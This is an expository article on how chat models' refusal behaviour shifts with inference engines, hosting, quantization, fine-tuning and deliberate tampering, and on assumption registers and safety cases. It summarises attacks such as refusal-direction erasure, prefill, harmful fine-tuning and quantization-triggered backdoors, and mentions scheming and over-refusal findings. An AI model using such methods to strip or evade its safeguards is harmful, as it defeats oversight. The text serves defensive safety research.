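Readers of published research often can't tell which engine the researchers used. Pape and colleagues surveyed more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 in which the researchers had run open models themselves. Of these, 2,257 (about a quarter) provided no code, and only 36% of that group named the engine. When a paper provides code, a reader may be able to work out the engine from the files, but only about 63% of the 6,098 papers that linked directly to a GitHub repository included a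 description of the software environment. Many published harmful-answer rates for open models therefore come from configurations that nobody can fully reconstruct.

### The same model from different hosts

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which choose the engine for them. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this market in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, using data from the last three months of 2025. The data came from AI Ping, which passes customers' requests on to hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. Prices for popular models mostly stayed close to the original developer's, but speed, maximum conversation length and error handling varied much more.

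The study did not test refusals or compare the quality of the hosts' answers, so it provides no evidence that one host is less safe than another. It does show that a model's name leaves much of the configuration unspecified. Li and colleagues warn that a host may compress or fine-tune the weights, rewrite prompts, add safety filters or change the default decoding settings, and that a customer can't confirm from the name that two hosts run identical weights. Several of the authors work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ. This is a reason to treat their speed and cost figures with more caution than their warning, which concerns what they could not verify.

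Some of the measured differences could affect safety indirectly. A host with a lower limit on conversation length may force software to shorten the history sooner, which may remove a user's instructions. In the sample, 77.1% of default routing set-ups chose hosts for performance, such as speed, so two requests from the same user could go to different companies with different settings.

The errors could also mislead a safety tester. Some hosts reported a failed request as successful and returned an empty reply. A program that counts every reply without harmful content as safe would include these failures, so a model on an unreliable host would appear well behaved. Testers need to record empty replies separately and resend those requests.

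For many open models, the hosting company is the closest thing to an integrator. It could run the original developer's test requests through its own service and publish the results. Customers would learn more about refusals from those results than from the model's name.

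## The assumption of intact weights

A developer's safety tests apply to one exact set of weights, but people who download an open model change those weights. A hosting company or someone with a laptop may run a compressed copy, and others train the model for a new task or remove its refusals. Only the people removing refusals are trying to make the model less safe, but compression and further training can also have that effect.

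### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Developers usually release each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization stores it with fewer bits. In a common 4-bit method, software divides the weights into groups of 64 and replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 values spaced evenly between the group's lowest and highest weights.

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.75 to 0.75. The 16 allowed values are then 0.1 apart, and four of the weights change like this:

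| Original weight | Rounded weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.35 | +0.03 |
| −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The software stores a 4-bit code for each weight and two 16-bit numbers for each group of 64 weights, which comes to 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. Using 8-bit codes instead allows 256 values and reduces the largest possible error in this group from 0.05 to about 0.003.

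A model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results. If all four inputs are 1, the rounding errors cancel and the sum is 1.00 before and after rounding. If the inputs are 2, −1, 1 and 1, rounding raises the sum from 1.54 to 1.65. The effect of rounding therefore depends on both the size of the errors and the inputs they are multiplied by. Harmful requests produce their own patterns of activations, so rounding could make refusals more or less likely.

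### Two shifts of opposite sign

Earlier studies disagreed about whether 4-bit copies of models refuse more or less than their originals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with the originals, with the main tests fixed in advance. Kaya gave each copy the same requests as its original and counted the outcomes that changed in each direction. An 8-bit copy served as a control because its rounding errors are very small.

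The control was useful because even harmless rounding changes a lot of text. Most of the 8-bit replies differed in wording from the original's, and a judge model's verdict changed on 3–10% of requests. But about as many verdicts changed to harmful as to harmless, so the rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance.

One test used 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The other used 400 jailbreak requests and let the model open the reply itself. The table shows how the 4-bit copies' rate of harmful or compliant answers differed from the original's, in percentage points:

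| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak requests | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B are clearly more than chance. For Qwen2.5-3B, 68 requests got a harmful answer only from the 4-bit copy and 33 only from the original, which raised the rate of harmful answers from 18.0% to 24.2%. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak requests, down from 45.0% for the original.

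The size of Qwen's shift is uncertain. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which version had produced them, and found an increase of 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge came from replies cut off at 128 tokens. The judge tended to count only replies that already contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it.

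Llama's 4-bit copy refused jailbreak-style requests more readily but was no better at recognising harm, so its shift only looks like an improvement. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in that style, compared with 9.5% before rounding. If every reply that doesn't comply counts as a refusal, signal detection theory puts d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, at about 1.4 both before and after rounding, while λ, the threshold for refusing, falls from 0.59 to 0.32.

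### Changing the pattern of the errors

Perhaps any change of that size to the weights would have had the same effect. To test this, Kaya built copies with errors as large as the real ones but arranged differently. In the four-weight example, with inputs 2, −1, 1 and 1, the real errors raise the sum by 0.11. Reversing their signs lowers it by 0.11, and shuffling them into the order +0.01, 0, −0.04, +0.03 raises it by only 0.01.

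| Errors added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak requests |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three copies) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three copies) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shuffled and random copies shifted by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, far from the shifts produced by the actual rounding errors. Reversing the errors reversed the shift, and larger errors produced larger shifts. Kaya concludes that the change in refusals comes from the specific rounding error and is not a general response to disturbances of that size.

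The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so some property of the errors had an effect even when they were out of order. Neither reversed copy differed from its original by more than chance could explain, but both clearly differed from the real 4-bit copies. Six random copies per model is also a small sample.

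Simpler measures predicted refusals poorly, as expected if the specific error matters. Q4_K_M, a common GGUF format, uses 5 bits per weight and shifted neither model, while another 5-bit format raised Qwen's rate by 4.1 points. Even with errors half the real size, Llama complied 5.8 points less often. It still assigned the original model's ordinary replies almost exactly the same probability as before, so a routine check on ordinary text would probably have passed it. The real errors moved both models' activations along the refusal direction, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged.

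Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, and otherwise comparing each 4-bit file with its original. The experiments used only greedy decoding on models with three to four billion parameters, so they can't show what 4-bit rounding does to chat models in general. The two clear shifts went in opposite directions, so there may be no general answer.

### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

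People who compress models usually check that the copy still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether they can rely on that check to protect refusals as well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models with up to seven billion parameters. In ten of them, quality held steady or nearly so while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 points. Some examples, in percentage points:

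| Model and format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

GPTQ and AWQ, 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round, account for seven of the ten cases. The quality score measures how closely a reply resembles a reference answer. One compressed copy scored eight points higher than its original, which is odd and suggests that something besides the rounding may have changed, such as the length of the replies. Even so, anyone who relied on the score would have approved that copy.

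For Llama-3.2-3B, the name of the quantization method is a poor guide to its effect on refusals. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each lowered this model's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests, AWQ made no clear difference and GPTQ made the model comply 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different requests and made their own quantized copies of the model, so both results can be right. Both found that Q4_K_M had little effect on refusals, and the largest change across Kadadekar's six models was 2.7 points.

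Kadadekar also found that as copies refused less, their refusals began in more varied ways, which could serve as an early warning. A threshold on this variation alone would have flagged nine of the ten dangerous copies and cleared about half of all the compressed ones. But Kadadekar chose the threshold using the same copies, so anyone using it elsewhere would have to recalibrate it, and a copy that passed would still need a safety test.

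Quantization can change safety behaviors unevenly. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B followed explicit instructions about as well as the original, 82.3% of the time compared with 83.3%. But it complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%, and gave harmful answers to 19.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 14.7%. The paper gives no margins of error, but with 300 requests per test, the rise in deception is probably real, while the rise on SORRY-Bench could be chance. Quantizing with AWQ instead lowered the SORRY-Bench rate to 11.0%.

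Incoherent replies probably inflated the harmful-answer rate for a smaller model in the same study. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B appeared to give harmful answers 77.6% of the time, up from 56.7%, but the share of its replies that were incoherent, mostly because of repetition, also rose from 3% to 42%.

Some methods train the model while compressing it. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time. After 4-bit compression with ten harmless training examples, the rate was between 17% and 42%, depending on the method. With ten examples chosen to encourage compliance, it was between 71% and 85%. A company that uses such a method to save memory may not realize that it is also fine-tuning the model.

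*Q-resafe* also complicates the advice about 8 bits. It reports tests of AWQ, which involves no such training, at a high temperature. The original Llama model gave harmful answers 29.8% of the time, the 8-bit copy 39.1% and the 4-bit copy 42.4%. An 8-bit copy may therefore need testing as well, particularly if its users will sample at high temperatures.

### Further training on harmless data

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on about 100 harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that fine-tuning on widely used sets of ordinary instructions could weaken its refusals. The later work on chat templates described above showed that the format of the new data also affects the damage.

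Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether the damage also depends on how much the new data resembles the data used for safety training. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did the safety training themselves:

1. They took the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and a pool of about 7,700 harmful requests with safe replies.
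2. They represented each example by a model's activations at its last token, and measured how similar each safety example was to the new data.
3. They trained separate models on the most similar safety examples, the least similar ones and a random selection.
4. They fine-tuned each model on the new data and tested it on harmful requests.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after further training on two harmless datasets, for models that had learned from 5,000 safety examples:

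| Model and new data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, summaries of conversations | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B, general instructions | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, summaries of conversations | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

After further training, models whose safety data resembled the new data did worse than the others, by up to 10.3 points. But before that training, the 7B models gave harmful answers only about 7% of the time and the 13B models 10–17%, so most of the damage happened regardless of similarity. Part of the largest gap was probably there from the start, since the 13B models with similar safety data began about six points worse on average.

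In one exception, with only 1,000 safety examples and general instructions as the new data, the 7B model trained on a random selection did worst, at 56.3%. A company can use similarity to help choose between models to fine-tune, but not to establish that the result will be safe.

Mixing safety examples into the new data had a larger effect. When Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples equal to 3% of the general instructions, the 7B rates fell from 44.7% to 27.7% for the most similar group and from 39.7% to 17.3% for the least similar.

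Fine-tuning on narrow data can be especially damaging. A 7B model trained on the whole safety pool gave harmful answers 3.3% of the time. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless requests that all had the same format, the rate rose to 69.7%, slightly higher than the 64.0% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. A company that screens its training data for harmful content would not catch the harmless set.

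### What happened to models people actually shared

Experiments like these use models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined fine-tuned models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. It compared eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B and four based on Qwen3-1.7B with the original chat models on 15 public tests.

The Llama group scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average, but individual results ranged from 17.5 points worse to 6.2 points better. Meta's own base model, which has no chat training, scored worst. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Another model, whose uploader had deliberately removed its refusals, lost only 1.9 points. Either the removal hardly worked or these tests are not very sensitive for such a small model.

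The Qwen group lost no safety on average, but its over-refusal rate rose by 20.1 points. The clearest case was a model fine-tuned to call software functions, which became 18.5 points safer and 29.7 points more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Neither the uploaders' descriptions nor the angle between each model's refusal direction and the original's predicted these changes well. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models of different kinds, including some deliberately made unsafe, so the averages don't describe a typical upload. The spread between models is more informative because it shows that someone choosing a fine-tuned model has to test that particular one.

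They also propose a repair that needs no further training. It finds a safety direction v, similar to the refusal direction, in the original chat model and changes each affected weight matrix W of the fine-tuned one to

W + α · v(vᵀW).

This strengthens the part of the layer's output that lies along v, by 20% when α = 0.2. The repair raised the Llama group's average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. The Qwen models also became safer, but with a sharper trade-off against usefulness. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the repair would stop a person who can edit the weights.

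### Deliberate tampering

The most systematic evidence on deliberate changes comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. For each combination of model and tampering method, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. It graded replies from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model helped with a harmful request.

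The limit on lost knowledge matters because tampering can damage a model as well as remove its safeguards. Without the limit, one version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, but its accuracy on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to every request but give little useful help.

Even with the limit, every model's worst score was above 0.74. Most of the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on larger ones gave similar scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

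Defences helped little. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack. The most resistant used a method called TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, including one that, after tuning, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07.

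Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that two defences against harmful fine-tuning themselves assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. When the researchers instead erased the refusal direction from the weights, attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0–2% to 73–96% for a defence called SEAM. For the other defence, TAR, they rose from 5% to 26%, from 4% to 62% and from 29% to 33% on three test sets.

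These figures describe a persistent attacker, because the researchers created up to 96 edited versions of a model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. But trying just ten versions, chosen using separate requests, kept about 85% of the effect on average.

Like the training described earlier for missing templates, the remedy Kuo and colleagues propose breaks the condition during training. At each step, they erase the refusal direction from a copy of the model and train the model so that the copy also becomes less likely to produce harmful text. On a small Gemma model, this cut the success rate of erasing the direction from 93% to 49%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the remedy alone did nothing against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it lowered the success rate of fine-tuning from 77% in the undefended model to 43%, and that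 of erasing the direction from 99% to 67%.

Tampering doesn't need much data either. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that training on a single, fairly mild request undid the safety training of 15 language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It gives a breakdown for only one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where harmful answers increased in every category of SORRY-Bench, including the many unrelated to that request. Microsoft advises anyone who adapts a model to run safety tests alongside the usual capability tests.

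Compression and tampering can also overlap. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues in which an attacker prepares a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. The person who quantizes it means no harm and may have tested the original carefully.

### Is the assumption worth testing for open weights?

A developer could reasonably see little point in testing this assumption before releasing open weights. From the *TamperBench* results, the developer can already predict that someone with the weights, some skill and a little computing power can remove the refusals. Measuring the exact refusal rate after tampering would not stop them. A good result could even mislead people, since both defences that Kuo and colleagues examined had looked strong against the attacks their designers anticipated.

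However, this argument only covers people who want the refusals gone. Someone who downloads a 4-bit file to save memory, or fine-tunes a model to summarise conversations, usually doesn't want that and may not notice the change. The outcome for these users is unpredictable, and ranged from more refusals to far fewer depending on the file and the data. Testing therefore gives the developer results it can act on, for example by publishing a compressed copy that it has checked or supplying safety examples for others to mix into their training data.

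Harmless changes also leave more of a model's safety intact than malicious ones do. *TamperBench* searched for the most damaging settings in both cases, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. If developers gave up on refusals because attackers can remove them, they would also take that protection away from users whose copies still mostly have it.

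For deliberate tampering, measuring what the model can do without its refusals is more useful than measuring how often it refuses. The developer can assume that the refusals will disappear, remove them in-house, and test how much the model could then help with a dangerous task. If it could help a great deal, no result about refusals would make the weights safe to release. The developer would have to keep the weights on its own servers or make the model less capable of that task.

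### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Prompting a model, editing its weights or compressing it can't make it do something it never learned how to do. Kuo and colleagues argue for never teaching a model harmful knowledge, because the defences they tested suppress that knowledge without removing it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

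The model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model was still about two and a half times as successful as the one it replaced, so general progress had added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. Hacking may be especially hard to leave out because finding and exploiting flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. Removing hacking ability would also take it away from people who defend networks.

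The case is a limited test of the idea in another way. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the models' similar size that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, K3.1 Pro's weights probably still contain whatever K3 learned about cyberattacks in pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data would do more to keep that knowledge out of the weights, but a developer would have to decide to do it before pretraining, the most expensive part of training.

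Removing a skill also means an attacker has to train it back in, which requires suitable data and perhaps far more computing power than erasing refusals. Erasing refusals only gives access to knowledge the model already has. The drop from 90.5% to 81% applies to the model as Moonshot released it. To learn how well the removal would hold up, a developer would have to fine-tune the model on hacking material and measure how much training it takes to restore the score.

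## How a developer can list the assumptions

Researchers have mostly tested the five conditions one at a time, on models that someone else had already released. A developer has to consider all of them before release, for every way it plans to offer the model. The following procedure is a synthesis of methods from safety engineering and findings about chat models, not an established standard:

1. Trace one request from the user's message to the reply, and record every fixed value.
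2. Compare those values in training, in testing and on each surface, meaning each way of reaching the model, such as an app or an API.
3. Note who can change each value.
4. Mark each value on each surface as enforced, stated, tested or none of these.
5. Add entries from incidents and published studies.

The result is a register with one row per condition, each a candidate assumption until someone tests it.

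### Filling in the register

First, an engineer should log what the software sends to the model, because this can differ from the intended input, as happened with Grok's outdated instructions and Ollama's extra token. The log should cover the exact tokens, the decoding settings, the version of each file and any default that nobody chose, such as a penalty for repeated words.

The second step can show that two results from the same company describe different configurations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports benchmark scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. But when Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5's behavior as an agent, it mostly left out the extra safeguards in its products. Both choices are reasonable, since customers want to know how the product performs and safety testers want to know what the model does on its own. A register would list both configurations side by side.

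The developer's own staff can also change a value. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced Claude Fable 5's blocking of biology requests by about 85% in August 2026, two months after release, because the filters were stopping too many harmless ones. Filters are part of the serving software, so this changed the deployment configuration even if the weights stayed the same.

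An earlier change to the same model was harder for users to notice. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described Anthropic's plan for silent interventions in some requests about AI development. The company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic and dropped the plan after researchers protested. According to a revision of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the replacement safeguard passes such requests to an Opus model. A register for Fable 5 would therefore need a row recording which model writes the reply.

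New features can also add rows. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. A programmer can choose this mode, but only Anthropic knows whether it changes the computation and whether the safety tests covered it.

### A worked register

Suppose a developer is about to release an 8-billion-parameter chat model in an app, through an API and as downloadable weights. The developer ran its safety training and release tests with one chat template and conversations of up to six turns. The tests used the app's system prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and one reply per request. The developer then repeated some of the tests without a system prompt and at a temperature of 1.0, the highest its API allows.

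| Condition in the main tests | Who can change it | App | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own chat template | Users and people who upload copies | Enforced | Enforced | None |
| The app's system prompt | Programmers, users of the weights | Enforced | Tested without a prompt | Tested without a prompt |
| The model writes its whole reply | Programmers, users of the weights | Enforced | None | None |
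| Conversations of up to six turns | Anyone who keeps typing | None | None | None |
| Complete history, without compaction | The app's software, programmers, users of the weights | None | None | None |
| Temperature of 0.7 | Programmers, users of the weights | Enforced | Tested up to 1.0 | None |
| One reply per request | Anyone who asks again | None | None | None |
| One inference engine | The developer, hosting companies, users of the weights | Enforced | Enforced | None |
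| 16-bit weights | The developer, people who upload copies, users of the weights | None | Enforced | None |
| No further training | Users of the weights | Enforced | Enforced | Stated |

Sixteen of the 30 cells contain "none". Half of these concern the downloaded weights, but four concern the app, even though the company controls almost everything there. The company breaks two of the conditions in the app, because it compacts long chats and runs an 8-bit copy of the weights to save memory. The people who tested the model may not know this, although the people who run the app do.

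The download page tells users to apply the supplied template "for best results", but this doesn't count as stating the assumption because the advice isn't about safety. The page's warning that further training can weaken refusals does count. In the system prompt row, "tested" means only that the model was tested without a system prompt, not with a different one.

Some of the gaps are easy to close. The developer can make the API reject prefills, and can either test the app's 8-bit copy or stop using it. It can't enforce restrictions on how people use downloaded weights, so for those it has to rely on training, testing and warnings.

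### Connecting the register to a safety claim

A register helps with a release decision once the developer connects it to a specific claim. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power make this connection with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable when people use it in a particular way. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

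The scope describes the system and the assumptions under which the argument holds, so most of the register belongs there. For the invented model, the objective might be a harmful-answer rate of at most 3% in the app. The scope would then limit this claim to the tested system prompt, 16-bit weights and complete conversations of up to six turns. By writing out the scope, the developer would see that the claim doesn't yet apply to its own app, which uses 8-bit weights.

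Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask for a broader description, the "system-in-context". It covers what is part of the system being assessed, what belongs to its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the claim is in force. Their example is a fictional robotics company that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code. The company vouches for the model together with its own software, permissions and monitoring, but not for the model as Google supplies it. The claim lasts three months, and moving to a new version of Gemini requires a new check before the agent can add code again.

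For the 8-billion-parameter model, the boundary would include the app. For the API, programmers' prompts would be part of the environment. The developer might put deliberate tampering out of scope for claims about refusals, since it can assume that tampering will succeed. But it could also make the register look better by moving every inconvenient assumption out of scope. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest asking whether a case succeeds only because someone has narrowed the boundary.

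A defeater is a reason a claim could be false or the argument for it unsound. Each "none" entry in the register suggests one, such as "the app compacts long chats, and nobody has tested refusals after compaction". The developer can show by testing that the defeater is wrong, change the system so that it no longer applies, or make a weaker claim.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) rank defeaters by four factors: how much they would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether they would break its logic, how likely they are to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve them. The app's 8-bit copy would rank high because it affects every app user and takes little work to test, even though Kaya found little change from 8-bit rounding. Prefill on the API would also rank high, because it worked on all 50 open models that Struppek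 and colleagues tested, and the developer can easily block it.

A long list of assumptions also makes a claim harder to support. If assumption i holds with probability pᵢ, then

Pr(all the assumptions hold) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ),

whether or not the assumptions depend on one another. With ten assumptions at 99.5% each, the bound is 95%. At 95% each, it falls to 50%. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the same kind of bound to combine the guarantees of successive safety checks on an AI agent.

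Barrett, Fox and colleagues ran into this problem with a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. It had only seven components, but each needed a confidence of 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%, and they doubt that developers can be so sure about uncertain future events. This is a reason to enforce assumptions where possible, since a developer can be nearly certain that its server rejects prefills but not of how thousands of programmers will write their system prompts.

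### Watching for assumptions that stop holding

An assumption that holds at release can fail later. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) that engineers should derive warning signs from the assumptions behind a system's safety. A leading indicator in this sense shows that an assumption has failed or is weakening, ideally before an accident happens. The engineers also decide in advance what to do about it. For the invented model, a few of the indicators might be:

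| Condition | Warning sign | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| The app's system prompt | The logged prompt differs from the tested one | Restore the tested prompt |
| Conversations of up to six turns | More than 5% of app chats run longer | Test conversations of the new length |
| One reply per request | An account sends a refused request ten times | Limit repeats and test with many tries |
| 16-bit weights | A 4-bit copy passes 10,000 downloads | Test that copy and publish the result |

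These signs show that a condition has changed but don't show whether the model has become less safe, so most of the responses involve a test. The signs also work much better on the developer's own servers, because the developer gets no logs when someone runs downloaded weights on a laptop. For downloaded weights, it has to rely on public information, such as which copies are popular.

Setting the thresholds before release matters because a company with a successful product has reasons to explain away a warning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that merely confirms a decision. They argue that work on AI safety cases has focused too much on the moment of deployment, while other industries maintain a case from the start of development until they retire the system. A developer that starts its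 register a week before release can do little more than test and warn, because it has missed the chance to vary the template or the system prompt in the safety training data.

### What developers disclose now

Anthropic publishes the most detail on system prompts. Its model reports give results for both the API with no added instructions and claude.ai, and these can differ a lot. In a test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases on the API and 60.2% on claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for this. In another test, Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections in both settings.

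Anthropic also reports on parts of the conversation history. Besides its tests of long conversations, the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was slightly more susceptible than its predecessor to prefills and harmful system prompts. Anthropic gives success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts for attacks that hide instructions in web pages or emails, to show the effect of repetition. Its servers fix the template and the weights, and on the newest models they mostly fix the decoding settings too.

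The system card for Claude Fable 5 shows why it matters which surface a result comes from. Anthropic addressed some declines in safety largely through the claude.ai system prompt, which developers using the API don't get automatically. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes the card's reported decline in the handling of self-harm risks and criticises Anthropic for quietly placing such findings beneath a reassuring headline. A register with a column for each surface would make them harder to overlook.

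OpenAI has publicly stated the assumption about long conversations, and it doesn't let programmers change the temperature of GPT-6 Astra. Its tests of that model include challenging requests from production and human red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It also measured over-refusal. Requests from production can include conditions that nobody thought to test.

A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. This warning is correct, but a developer can't do much with it without knowing which settings matter. The revision also identifies which of the tests OpenAI built after training, which is useful for the second step of the procedure.

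Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its models could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the case covers only use inside Google and relies on the company's own oversight. A customer who buys access to the model doesn't get that oversight. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply explicit conditions of use with their models, much as car-part suppliers do, and tie test results to an identified configuration. A customer would have the same problem with refusals if they relied on a refusal rate measured with someone else's system prompt.

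The developers of the open-weight Indian-language model described earlier advise logging three of the five conditions: the template, the decoding settings and the weights' quantization.

Parts of a register of assumptions already exist, but they are scattered across system cards, release notes and programmers' guides. Someone building a product on Claude would have to read all of these to learn that the model was tested without a system prompt, that the server blocks prefills and that compaction can remove a user's instructions.

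### Assumptions that nobody has thought of

A list can't include assumptions that nobody has thought of. Lin and colleagues found the effect of a trailing space by accident, and a developer listing assumptions a year earlier would probably have left it out.

Some of the procedure doesn't depend on imagination, however. A program that compares the exact tokens used in testing with those sent by the app will find an extra space even if nobody suspects that spaces matter. For changes that haven't happened yet, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest borrowing from HAZOP, a method in which engineers apply a fixed set of guidewords to each part of a system. They propose it for checking a safety case, but it also works on the parts of a deployment configuration:

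| Guideword | Template | History | System prompt | Decoding and serving | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No control tokens | Earlier turns missing | No prompt | No random sampling | Does not apply |
| More | A trailing space | Hundreds of turns | An added safety sentence | A higher temperature or more tries | Further training |
| Part of | No role labels | A summary that omits a rule | A shortened prompt | Fewer tokens to choose from | Fewer bits per weight |
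| Other than | Another model's template | A reply opening the model didn't write | Role-play text | Another engine | An erased refusal direction |

The table covers most of the changes that researchers have studied, but such a table is easy to fill in after reading their results, so it doesn't prove that a developer using the same words in 2023 would have found the trailing space. The method does at least require someone to consider each combination and write down why it doesn't matter.

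Barrett, Fox and colleagues argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and recommend bringing in external challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. A developer could give these challengers its register of assumptions and ask them to try to add one.

The developer can also record what it knows it doesn't understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a separate list for this, which records how well the decision-maker understands each entry and whether the decision depends on understanding it. The developer of the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, may not know why 4-bit rounding changes some models' refusals. This doesn't matter for the app, which uses 8 bits, but it matters for the downloaded weights, because many users will run 4-bit copies and a test of one copy may not predict how another behaves.

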